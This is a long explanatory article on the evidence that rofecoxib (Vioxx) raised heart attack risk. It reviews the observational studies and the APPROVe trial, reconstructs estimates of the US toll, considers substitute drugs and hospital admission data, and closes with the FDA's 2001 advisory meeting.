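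Wayne Ray and colleagues published one of the first of these studies in 2002. They followed 378,776 people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, public insurance for people on low incomes, of whom 24,132 took rofecoxib. New users of more than 25 mg a day had 1.93 times the rate of heart attack or cardiac death of people who took no NSAID (confidence interval 1.09 to 3.43), but this estimate was based on only a dozen events. The study supported the suspicion about the 50 mg dose used in VIGOR, but found no increase at the ordinary doses of 25 mg or less.

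Daniel Solomon and colleagues (2004) studied 54,475 patients aged 65 and over, 941 of them on rofecoxib. In the first 30 days of use, rofecoxib users had 1.40 times the heart attack risk of celecoxib users, according to a results table in Karha and Topol. The risk rose with dose, and the excess disappeared after 90 days.

A study of 166,964 elderly people in Ontario by Muhammad Mamdani and colleagues found no increased risk with rofecoxib compared with taking no NSAID (relative risk 1.0). The study excluded anyone who filled only one prescription or took the drug for less than 30 days. If the danger was greatest in the first weeks, as Solomon's figures suggested, these exclusions would have removed many of the people rofecoxib harmed.

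David Graham, the FDA scientist who had testified to the Senate, led the largest study, which used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with more than six million members in California. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) identified 1,394,764 members who had filled an NSAID prescription between 1999 and 2001. In 2.3 million person-years of follow-up, they found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, meaning sudden cardiac death or a heart attack that led to hospital admission.

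They analysed the data as a nested case-control study, which saves researchers from having to reconstruct the daily drug use of more than a million people. It works like this:

1. Start with a defined group of people, here the NSAID users, and find everyone in it who has a heart attack. These are the cases.
2. For each case, pick at random a few members of the same group who were still free of heart attack on that date. These are the controls. Graham and colleagues picked four for each case, of the same age and sex and from the same part of California.
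3. Look up which drug each case and each control was taking on that date.
4. Compare the two sets. If rofecoxib is no more dangerous than celecoxib, the mix of the two drugs should be the same among cases as among controls.

The result is an odds ratio, which estimates the relative risk because the controls are a sample of the people still at risk on each date. High-dose rofecoxib had 10 cases and 8 controls, a ratio of 1.25, while celecoxib had 126 cases and 491 controls, a ratio of 0.26. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.9. The published figures also account for the matching and, in the last column, for each patient's other risk factors.

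| Current drug | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio before adjustment | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 1 | 1 |
| Rofecoxib, all doses | 68 | 196 | 1.32 | 1.59 (1.10 to 2.32) |
| Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.17 | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) |
| Rofecoxib, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 4.78 | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) |

The table shows that the 1.39 million people included 8,143 cases, only 68 of whom were taking rofecoxib at the time. The high-dose result is based on just 18 people, but it is clear enough and agrees with VIGOR and with Ray's study.

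The standard-dose result was the most relevant to most patients, but it was uncertain. The confidence interval just includes 1, although the difference between 0.99 and 1.01 matters little. The adjustment for differences between patients is a bigger source of uncertainty. The odds ratio was only 1.17 before adjustment, and it rose because celecoxib users had more heart disease to begin with. Adjusting for this was right, but much of the apparent excess risk therefore depends on how well a score built from prescriptions and hospital visits measures a person's risk of heart attack.

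The estimated risk also depended on the comparison group. Celecoxib users had slightly fewer heart attacks than people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. Compared with those former users, standard-dose rofecoxib users had an odds ratio of only 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71).

Kaiser's files also lacked reliable information on smoking, aspirin and family history. The researchers telephoned a random sample of controls and reached 817. Answers did not differ significantly between people taking different drugs, which is reassuring, but only 81 of those reached were taking rofecoxib.

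The Kaiser data also counted against the hypothesis that naproxen protects the heart. People on naproxen had, if anything, slightly higher odds of a heart attack than former NSAID users (odds ratio 1.14, 1.00 to 1.30).

### APPROVe

The evidence still lacked a long trial comparing an ordinary dose with placebo. APPROVe provided one, though Merck had set it up to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps from growing back in the colon. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) described 2,586 patients, with an average age of 59, at 108 centres in 29 countries. They were to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for three years. Outside committees, again without knowing who was taking rofecoxib, reviewed every possible thrombotic event.

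In the APPROVe trial, reviewers confirmed thrombotic events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 15.0 and 7.8 per 1,000 patient-years, an excess of 7.2, and the relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Most of the excess events were heart attacks (21 against 9) and strokes. Ten patients died in each group. The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

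Because the trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the excess risk. The trial used 25 mg, a dose that arthritis patients took every day. It also tested Merck's aspirin argument to some extent, since about a sixth of the patients were taking low-dose aspirin when they joined. Aspirin use made no significant difference to the excess risk.

APPROVe was a fairly small trial with 72 thrombotic events, so the true risk on rofecoxib could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 3 times the risk on placebo. Seventeen patients on rofecoxib developed heart failure or fluid on the lungs, compared with four on placebo, and the difference appeared after only five months. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) rose by 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell slightly on placebo. Adjusting for blood pressure barely changed the relative risk of thrombotic events, so blood pressure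 does not seem to have been the main cause of the extra events.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it said that the extra risk began after 18 months of daily use. A great deal depended on this. Few patients took the drug for that long, so if Merck was right, most users had never been in danger. The claim came from splitting the APPROVe results in half:

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rate per 100 patient-years, rofecoxib and placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
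|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 and 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 and 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The split at 18 months is weak evidence that the drug was safe before then. The confidence interval for the first 18 months runs from 0.64 to 2.15, which is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of risk. Bresalier and colleagues chose the 18-month mark after seeing the data. The rise in relative risk also came more from the placebo group than from the rofecoxib group. The event rate on rofecoxib rose by about 30% between the two periods, while the rate on placebo fell by two thirds, for no obvious medical reason. If the placebo rate had stayed at its average throughout, the relative risks would have been about 1.7 in the first period and 2.2 in the second.

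The paper supported its claim of an 18-month delay before the risk rose with a test of whether the relative risk had changed over time, which gave a P value of 0.01. In 2006 the journal published a correction. The analysis plan had called for a version of the test based on the logarithm of time, which gave a P value of 0.07, above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction withdrew the paper's statements about the delay.

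Another objection was that APPROVe could have missed lasting harm in patients who stopped early, because it counted events only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards. More people stopped taking rofecoxib (32%) than placebo (25%), many because of high blood pressure or swelling. The investigators therefore sought follow-up data for at least a year after treatment ended, and obtained them for 84% of patients. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a narrower measure that counted heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from a cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown cause. There were 59 such events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time. The data were consistent with an early increase in risk that persisted for a year after patients stopped treatment,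 though the excess in that year was not statistically significant on its own.

VICTOR, a British trial, also pointed to an early risk. It was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented relapse after bowel cancer surgery, with 7,000 patients taking either 25 mg of the drug or placebo. Only 2,434 had been recruited when Merck withdrew the drug. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Kerr, Dunn and colleagues, 2007) reports that 15 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed thrombotic event, against 6 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86). Half of the rofecoxib patients had taken it for 7.4 months or less, so hardly any had reached 18 months.

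That result is fragile on its own. The rofecoxib group happened to include more people with diabetes, and adjusting for such differences gave a relative risk of 2.41, with a confidence interval that included 1. On the narrower measure of heart attack, stroke and death, the relative risk was 1.60, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 4.51.

But both trials and patient records suggest that the risk began early. In VIGOR, the groups' results diverged after a month. In study 090, the possible excess appeared within six weeks. Solomon's patients were at greatest risk in the first 30 days. In Quebec's health records, people over 65 on their first rofecoxib prescription had 1.67 times the heart attack rate of people who took no NSAID (1.21 to 2.30), and half of those heart attacks came within nine days of starting the drug.

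Graham and colleagues also reported that the rofecoxib users in their study who had heart attacks had been taking the drug for an average of 113 days. This is weak evidence that the risk began early, because most people took rofecoxib for short periods, so any heart attacks they had while taking it would have come early whatever the cause. Patient records can also make a risk seem to fade over time, because if the drug quickly harms the most vulnerable patients, those who remain on it are hardier. Taken together, though, the evidence fits much better with a risk that starts within weeks or months than with one that starts only after 18 months.

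### When was the evidence sufficient?

Before APPROVe, Merck's best evidence for the drug came from two placebo-controlled trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. Participants assigned to the drug took 25 mg a day, and neither the interim results of September 2000 nor the final results of June 2003 showed a clear increase in thrombotic events. Merck had also pooled 23 of its trials, with more than 28,000 patients, and found no significant excess of these events compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen.

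These results partly explain why competent people disagreed, but they would also be common if rofecoxib raised the risk moderately. According to the formula for trial size, a trial needs about 370 events to have a 90% chance of detecting a 40% increase in risk, so a trial with a few dozen events will usually miss it.

Jüni and colleagues examined what an outsider could have known about rofecoxib's risk, and when. They did a cumulative meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials of the drug in arthritis and back pain, all sponsored by Merck, adding trials in the order their data became available to see how the combined estimate changed over time. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24. They concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

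That conclusion depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. When Jüni and colleagues sorted the trials by comparator, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and 1.04 against placebo. Merck could fairly have said that this pattern supported its argument. Jüni and colleagues correctly noted that the differences among the three figures could be due to chance (P = 0.41), but the interval for the placebo comparison ran from 0.34 to 3.12, which was too wide to provide much evidence against either side.

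The argument is stronger if one simply corrects for naproxen. Multiplying 2.93 by the 0.86 from the observational studies gives about 2.5, and the lower end of the interval stays above 1. But that correction was not available in 2000, because most of the naproxen studies came out in 2002 or later. Repeatedly testing accumulating data also makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance, so a P value of 0.01 reached in this way is weaker evidence than it looks.

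Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen question by using only comparisons with placebo. They had access to something outsiders had lacked, Merck's own patient-level data, which had become public through lawsuits. Six of the 30 trials were unpublished. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, these held 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. The researchers counted deaths from any cause together with thrombotic events:

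| Data available by | Relative risk against placebo (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | below 0.001 |

The estimated risk fell sharply in the first half of 2001 and then hardly changed, while the confidence interval kept narrowing. An increase of about 40% is also roughly what one would expect from combining APPROVe, which found that the risk nearly doubled, with the Alzheimer's trials, which found little increase.

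A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the study "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", and all of its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. According to Medical Xpress (2009), Merck's chief executive had told senators in November 2004 that, until APPROVe, the combined trials showed no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events. The two sides disagreed partly because they counted different events. Merck counted events that a review committee had accepted, while Ross and colleagues counted what the trial doctors had reported, plus every death, including those unrelated to the heart. Unconfirmed reports add noise, which usually pulls a relative risk towards 1, so including them does not obviously explain an excess risk.

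Kweder defended the FDA by saying it needed long placebo-controlled trials to settle the matter. That was a reasonable view of the Kaiser and Tennessee studies. It is less persuasive as a reason the FDA waited until September 2004, because placebo-controlled trials already existed and nobody outside Merck had pooled them all.

The evidence was strong enough to justify some actions earlier than others. By February 2001, when the FDA's advisers met, VIGOR had shown a difference in heart attacks that chance could not plausibly explain. Merck's alternative explanation, that naproxen had protected patients, required naproxen to be about twice as effective as aspirin. This was enough to justify a prominent warning and a large trial designed to measure heart attacks, but doctors did not get the warning until the label changed in April 2002. The evidence from 2001 did not show that 25 mg a day was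 dangerous. By the spring of 2002, pooled data from placebo-controlled trials pointed to harm without any assumptions about naproxen, but the increase was around 40%, much smaller than the fivefold difference that had made VIGOR alarming.

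## From a relative risk to a national toll

At the end of their Kaiser study, published in early 2005, David Graham and his co-workers used relative risks from Merck's trials to estimate that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Graham had given senators almost the same range, 88,000 to 139,000, in November 2004.

### Rebuilding the estimate

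The calculation applies the formula for excess cases to each dose separately and adds the results:

excess cases = person-years × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Graham and his co-workers estimated exposure from the IMS Health count of 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for more than 25 mg a day. They took a relative risk of 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe. Their background rates came from the comparison groups of earlier NSAID studies and ranged from 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years in the CLASS trial of celecoxib to 12.4 in the Tennessee Medicaid study.

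Converting prescriptions into person-years requires one more number, the days of use per prescription, which they did not publish. A month's supply is the obvious guess. At 30 days each, 106.7 million prescriptions make 8.8 million person-years, and the formula gives 106,000 to 166,000 excess cases, well above the published range. At 25 days each they make 7.3 million person-years, and the formula gives the published range almost exactly:

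| Daily dose | Prescriptions | Person-years | Relative risk − 1 | Excess cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | Excess cases at 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg or less | 87.9 million | 6.02 million | 1 | 47,600 | 74,700 |
| More than 25 mg | 18.8 million | 1.29 million | 4 | 40,600 | 63,800 |
| Total | 106.7 million | 7.31 million | | 88,200 | 138,500 |

The figure of 25 days is therefore inferred from the answer. At one point in his written testimony, Graham gave the top of the range as 138,000, which supports the inference.

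High doses accounted for less than a fifth of prescriptions but 46% of the excess cases, because the calculation assigns them four times as much extra risk as lower doses.

### Testing the inputs

The top of the published range is about 1.6 times the bottom, and the two background rates differ by the same factor. The range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the background rate, not uncertainty about the relative risks of 5 and 2.

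The estimates of the national toll were imprecise. VIGOR's confidence interval for the relative risk of heart attack ran from 1.68 to 20.13, which alone would put the number of high-dose cases anywhere between 7,000 and 305,000. Even if the high-dose figure were right, APPROVe's interval for thrombotic events, 1.19 to 3.11, would put the total anywhere between about 50,000 and 221,000.

The prescription count is the most solid input. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) reprinted IMS figures for each year, and those for rofecoxib add up to 106.6 million prescriptions. But filled prescriptions don't show how much of the drug patients actually took. A Merck spokesman objected at the time that nobody could reliably measure actual use, and so nobody could reliably estimate the number of events.

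Senator Max Baucus told the Senate Finance Committee that two million patients were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, which allows a rough check on the assumption that each prescription lasted 25 days. Americans were then filling about 18.5 million Vioxx prescriptions a year. Each prescription would therefore have lasted about 39 days if all two million patients were American, or about 26 if a third of them lived abroad. The 25-day assumption is plausible and, if anything, cautious.

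It may be too long for the high dose, which the label recommended only for short-term pain. If those prescriptions lasted 10 days on average, the total would fall to between 64,000 and 100,000. Some patients certainly took 50 mg for much longer. In the Kaiser study, high-dose users who had a heart attack had been taking the drug for an average of 112 days.

The relative risk for the standard dose matters more, because most people took that dose. The placebo-controlled trials that Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled gave a relative risk of 1.43 instead of 2, and patient records gave lower estimates. *What do we know about communicating risk*, a review of how to explain drug risks to patients, lists a relative risk of 1.26 (1.17 to 1.36) for cardiovascular events with rofecoxib compared with no NSAID. That interval excludes a doubling, but only if the rofecoxib users and the non-users were otherwise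 alike.

The background rates are probably on the high side. The Tennessee figure comes from people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, who tend to be in worse health than other Americans their age. The Kaiser study recorded only 3.5 cases of serious coronary heart disease per 1,000 person-years, less than half the lower rate in the calculation. But many of those patients were younger people taking ibuprofen, and rofecoxib users were older. *Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moore, Derry and McQuay, 2007) reports 948 serious cardiovascular events in 99,400 person-years, or 9.5 per 1,000, across large trials of five COX-2 inhibitors. That figure includes strokes, so the rate of heart attacks alone was lower.

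The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were in the reconstruction.

| Assumption changed | Excess cases |
|---|---|
| None | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| Prescriptions last 30 days | 106,000 to 166,000 |
| High-dose prescriptions last 10 days | 64,000 to 100,000 |
| Relative risk of 1.43 at the standard dose | 61,000 to 96,000 |
| Kaiser odds ratios against former NSAID users (3.00 and 1.23) | 31,000 to 49,000 |
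| Relative risk of 1.26 at every dose | 15,000 to 24,000 |
| Background rate of 3.5 per 1,000 | 40,000 |

Most reasonable changes to the inputs lower the estimate, and combining several lowers it further. A background rate of 3.5 and a relative risk of 1.26 together give fewer than 7,000 cases, but that combination is hard to defend because it uses the lowest available value for each input and ignores the trials. Most alternatives still give a figure in the tens of thousands, though 88,000 is a poor lower bound.

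All these figures also depend on evidence that the risk began early. If it had begun only after 18 months of use, as Merck claimed, the toll would have been a small fraction of any figure in the table, because the average user took the drug for only about four months.

### Graham's 27,785 and Topol's 160,000

Graham had first given a much lower estimate in an internal memorandum dated 30 September 2004, the day Merck announced the withdrawal. The FDA posted the memorandum online in November. In it, he estimated 27,785 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 92.8 million prescriptions between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), a news digest on the website of a doctors' campaign group.

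The main difference was in the relative risks. The memorandum used the Kaiser results, which are excerpted in the encyclopedia entry *Drug Recalls*. In that draft they were 3.7 for the high dose and 1.5 for the standard dose, so the extra risk at the standard dose was half what APPROVe suggested. The memorandum also left out 2004, when Americans filled another 13.9 million prescriptions.

These two changes reduce the reconstructed range to between 45,000 and 70,000, still well above 27,785. Graham must also have assumed a lower background rate or shorter use. With 25 days per prescription and the same share of high-dose use, a background rate of about 5 per 1,000 person-years gives his figure. That rate is closer to the one observed in the Kaiser study than the rates he used afterwards are.

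The estimate of 27,785 cases also compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, so it counts the cases that Americans would have avoided by taking celecoxib instead. If celecoxib also raised the risk of heart attack, rofecoxib caused more cases than that. Graham told senators that the estimate was "extremely conservative" and that the trial results gave a more realistic one. But the trials supplied only the relative risks for that second estimate, and the background rates, which matter just as much, had to come from somewhere else.

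Graham also cited a higher figure from the cardiologist Eric Topol. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol noted that 3.5% of APPROVe patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. That excess of 16 per 1,000 would mean 160,000 events among 10 million patients.

This calculation is weak because the 16 per 1,000 built up over the whole trial, in which patients took rofecoxib for an average of about 2.4 years. Ten million people taking the drug for that long would accumulate 24 million person-years, more than three times the reconstructed total for the United States. Topol presented his figure as a potential risk, not a count of American cases, and more than 80 million people worldwide had taken the drug. But the figure includes strokes as well as heart attacks, so it should not be used as the upper end of a range that starts with Graham's.

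APPROVe's yearly rates can be used to estimate the American toll. The excess was 7.2 thrombotic events per 1,000 person-years, or about 53,000 events over 7.3 million person-years. This method needs no outside background rate, but it assumes that American users had the same underlying risk as the trial's patients and that everyone took 25 mg. Many users were older or sicker, and some took 50 mg, so the true figure could well be higher.

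### How many of the cases were fatal

Graham told the senators that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. The published paper said only that many of the excess cases were fatal, and cited a national figure of 44% for the share of heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths that are fatal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* attributes an estimate of up to 55,000 premature deaths to Graham's testimony. His written statement doesn't include that number, but it probably comes from taking 40% of 139,000, which is 55,600.

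Other evidence suggests that the fatal share was lower than 44%. Bruce Psaty testified at the same hearing that about 25% of heart attacks are fatal. In the Kaiser study, which counted sudden deaths outside hospital, 2,210 of the 8,143 cases (27%) were fatal. Applying 27% to the published range gives 24,000 to 38,000 deaths, compared with 39,000 to 62,000 at 44%.

Both calculations assume that heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were as deadly as others, and the trials had too few deaths to test this. APPROVe had 20 more thrombotic events on rofecoxib than on placebo. If 30% to 40% of those extra events had been fatal, the rofecoxib group should have had six to eight more deaths, but ten patients died in each group. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The estimated number of deaths is therefore more uncertain than the estimated number of cases.

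Graham compared the toll to 500 to 900 airliners falling from the sky, or two to four a week for five years. He asked the senators to ignore the difference in fatality rates, but that difference is large, since most people survive a heart attack and very few survive an airliner crash.

### What patients would have taken instead

All the estimates except the first memorandum's compare rofecoxib with no drug or, at the high dose, with naproxen. But most people who took rofecoxib were in pain, and many would otherwise have taken another NSAID. The number of heart attacks the drug caused may therefore differ from the number an earlier withdrawal would have prevented.

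The best evidence on the alternatives came in 2013 from the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, an international group that pooled the records of individual trial participants. In *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Bhala, Emberson and colleagues analysed 280 trials that compared an NSAID with placebo and 474 that compared one NSAID with another. Their main outcome was major vascular events, defined as non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from vascular disease.

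| Drug, compared with placebo | Relative risk of a major vascular event (95% interval) | Relative risk of a serious stomach complication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.66) | 1.81 (1.17 to 2.81) |
| Diclofenac | 1.41 (1.12 to 1.78) | 1.89 (1.16 to 3.09) |
| Ibuprofen | 1.44 (0.89 to 2.33) | 3.97 (2.22 to 7.10) |
| Naproxen | 0.93 (0.69 to 1.27) | 4.22 (2.71 to 6.56) |

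For every 1,000 patients who took a COX-2 inhibitor or diclofenac for a year, three more had a major vascular event than among 1,000 patients on placebo, and one of those three events was fatal. Over 7.3 million person-years, that excess amounts to about 22,000 events, some 7,000 of them fatal.

This is a quarter of the lower published estimate, even though it includes strokes. One reason is that it averages the risk across all COX-2 inhibitors, and several studies found celecoxib safer than rofecoxib. The other is that its relative risk of 1.37 is far below the 2 and 5 used in the earlier calculation. Bhala and colleagues did find that the drugs raised risk by about the same proportion whatever a patient's starting risk, which justifies that calculation's step of multiplying a relative risk from healthy trial volunteers by the higher background rate of ordinary patients.

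The net toll depends heavily on which drug patients would have taken instead. An excess of three events per 1,000 at a relative risk of 1.37 implies a background rate of about 8 per 1,000. If every rofecoxib user had taken naproxen, the same arithmetic gives about 26,000 fewer vascular events. If they had all taken diclofenac, the difference would have been close to zero, and rofecoxib might even have led to slightly fewer events. The result for ibuprofen is similar but much less certain, because its confidence interval includes both no effect and a doubling of risk.

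Observational data support the same conclusion about diclofenac. In the review of risk communication, the relative risk was 1.44 for diclofenac, 1.26 for rofecoxib, 1.07 for ibuprofen and 0.98 for naproxen. In the Kaiser study, the odds ratio was 1.60 for diclofenac and 1.34 for rofecoxib, though both confidence intervals included 1.

But diclofenac was not the most likely substitute in the United States. Of the 1.39 million Kaiser patients, 991,000 had received ibuprofen and 435,000 naproxen. The trials in the 2013 analysis tested high doses of the older drugs, so someone who takes a few ibuprofen tablets for a sore knee probably runs less risk than the patients in those trials did. Stopping rofecoxib would therefore usually have reduced an American patient's risk of heart attack, though by less than a comparison with placebo implies. Patients who switched to ibuprofen or naproxen would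 also have had more stomach complications.

### Was the risk small?

A relative risk of 2 is modest compared with that of lung cancer from smoking, but it is not negligible for the patient. APPROVe's excess of 7.2 events per 1,000 person-years means one additional heart attack, stroke or similar event for about every 139 people treated for a year. Over the whole trial, there was about one additional event for every 62 people treated.

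The average American user took rofecoxib for much less time. If 20 million people accounted for 7.3 million person-years of use, they took the drug for an average of about 133 days, and at APPROVe's rate one in 380 would have had an extra event. Someone who took it for a week after dental surgery faced very little added risk, provided that the first days were not especially dangerous.

The same relative risk meant more extra heart attacks among patients at high risk. Psaty gave a rate of 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years for naproxen users in the community. If 25 mg of rofecoxib doubled that rate, one in 86 patients would have had an extra heart attack each year. If 50 mg multiplied it by five, as in VIGOR, one in 22 would have. The last figure is an extrapolation, because no trial measured the effect of the high dose in such patients and the relative risk of 5 is very uncertain.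 But a patient with heart disease who took 50 mg every day may have faced a large risk.

The published national estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases implies an average excess of 12 to 19 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, about two to three times the excess of thrombotic events in APPROVe. If that estimate is right, rofecoxib was quite dangerous for its average user, and the size of the market alone cannot explain the toll. The rate of three per 1,000 from the 2013 analysis fits the description of a small risk multiplied by mass exposure much better.

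### Heart attack admissions in Boston and Ontario

If rofecoxib caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, hospital admissions for heart attack might have risen when people started taking it and fallen when they stopped. Brownstein and colleagues looked for this pattern at two large Boston hospitals, which recorded 30,603 such admissions between January 1997 and March 2006.

The monthly rate of heart attack admissions was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale than before and after. Admissions peaked in 2001, as did prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib. A factory quality-control method that adds up each month's deviation from a baseline would have raised an alarm in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The excess ended one month after the drug's withdrawal. Heart attack patients were also about a year younger on average while the drug was on sale. Admissions for appendicitis,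 pneumonia and aortic aneurysm did not follow the same pattern, which makes a general change in who came to these hospitals less likely to explain the rise.

The rise is too large for rofecoxib to explain, although the timing is striking. Brownstein and colleagues put heart attack admissions in the United States at almost a million a year. An 18.5% rise would mean roughly 150,000 extra admissions a year, or about 800,000 over the drug's time on the market, which is about six times the upper end of the published estimate. The effect can also be estimated from prescriptions. In 2001 Americans filled 25.4 million rofecoxib prescriptions, or about 1.7 million person-years. Even with the higher background rate and the relative risks of 2 and 5, that use would have caused about 33,000 heart attacks, enough to raise national admissions by 3%. If celecoxib had been just as dangerous, the two drugs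 together would have added about 7%.

The early rise in heart attack admissions was also too large for rofecoxib to explain. In January 2000, admissions were 9.3% above the expected level, but Americans had filled fewer than five million rofecoxib prescriptions by the end of 1999. Under the same generous assumptions, those prescriptions would have caused about 6,000 heart attacks, well under 1% of a year's admissions.

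Something besides the drugs must have contributed, because the Boston rate was already rising between 1997 and 1998, before either drug was on sale. In 2000 cardiologists adopted a new definition of heart attack based on a more sensitive blood test, so hospitals began to count milder cases, though this cannot explain the fall in 2004. As a share of all patients admitted, heart attacks rose by 13% between 1997 and 2001, but by 2005 they were 16% below the 1997 level. If the withdrawal alone had caused the fall, the share would have returned to about its 1997 level. Brownstein and colleagues allowed for a steady long-term trend in their statistical models and still found rates 14% higher while rofecoxib was available, but an underlying trend that rose and then fell could still look like a drug effect.

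Mamdani, Juurlink and colleagues (*Gastrointestinal bleeding after the introduction of COX 2 inhibitors*, 2004) did a similar study of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario, where the public drug plan began to cover rofecoxib and celecoxib in April 2000. They found that by February 2002, admissions for heart attack or heart failure had not risen significantly beyond what earlier trends predicted.

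That result does not show that rofecoxib was harmless, because the expected rise in heart attacks was again small. The share of older people taking any NSAID grew by 5.8 percentage points, entirely because of the COX-2 inhibitors. If all the additional users had taken rofecoxib all year and it had doubled their risk, heart attacks among older people would have risen by about 6%. But many took celecoxib, and many took their drug only occasionally, so the likely rise was 1% to 3%, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide.

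### How a safer drug can cause more harm

In Ontario, the share of older people taking an NSAID rose by 41%, from 14.0% to 19.8%, and admissions for bleeding from the stomach or upper gut rose by 10%, from 15.4 to 17.0 per 10,000 people. Mamdani and colleagues put the increase at more than 650 admissions a year. Yet doctors were prescribing the new drugs because they caused less bleeding than the old ones.

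A patient who switches from an older NSAID to a COX-2 inhibitor lowers their risk of a bleed, while a patient who had taken no NSAID before raises it. The total number of bleeds therefore depends on how many patients of each kind take COX-2 inhibitors.

Suppose that 140,000 of a million older people use an older NSAID, and that serious stomach complications occur each year in 1 per 1,000 non-users, 4 per 1,000 users of older NSAIDs and 1.8 per 1,000 users of COX-2 inhibitors, in roughly the ratios found in the 2013 analysis. Suppose also that every NSAID causes three extra vascular events per 1,000 users, as diclofenac and the COX-2 inhibitors did.

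| What happens when the new drug arrives | Stomach complications a year | Vascular events caused by NSAIDs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | 1,420 | 420 |
| All 140,000 users switch to it | 1,112 | 420 |
| Half of them switch and 58,000 new users start | 1,312 | 594 |
| Nobody switches and 58,000 new users start | 1,466 | 594 |

Switching prevents 2.2 complications per 1,000 patients, while new use adds 0.8 per 1,000. The new drug therefore reduces bleeding overall as long as there are fewer than about 2.75 new users for every patient who switches. Vascular events have no such break-even point, because on these assumptions switching prevents none and new use adds to the total.

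Ontario most resembled the last row, since the use of older NSAIDs did not fall. But in that example bleeding rises by only 3%, not the 10% seen in Ontario. To explain the difference, the new users would have had to be about three times as prone to bleeding as other older people. That is conceivable, because Ontario's plan covered the new drugs only for patients who had significant stomach disease or had already tried at least three older NSAIDs without success. Something besides the new drugs may also have caused part of the increase.

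Evidence from British Columbia supports the view that the effect was real. The province's public plan paid for COX-2 inhibitors only after a written request and approval. The share of older people taking an NSAID there grew by 25%, about half as much as in Ontario over the same period, and admissions for bleeding did not change significantly.

Neither province's figures can prove that the drugs caused the bleeding. These are ecological studies, which compare totals for whole populations and do not show whether the people who bled were taking the new drugs. Mamdani and colleagues found no unexpected change in prescriptions for warfarin, steroids and aspirin, which also promote bleeding. But older people can buy aspirin and ibuprofen without a prescription, and the provincial records do not include those purchases.

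## How regulators set the risk against the benefits

The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999, changed its label in 2002 and had not asked for its removal when Merck withdrew it in 2004. The agency never ruled that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Kweder told senators that the FDA requires a drug's demonstrated benefit to outweigh its known risk in the population meant to take it. For rofecoxib, that meant weighing fewer bleeding ulcers against more heart attacks, and the result depended on the patient and on what they would otherwise have taken.

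### The advisory meeting of February 2001

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, according to Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. Berman recounts that the company wanted the FDA to remove the stomach warning from the label and approve rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA put the application to a committee of outside advisers on 8 February 2001, a day after the same committee discussed celecoxib.

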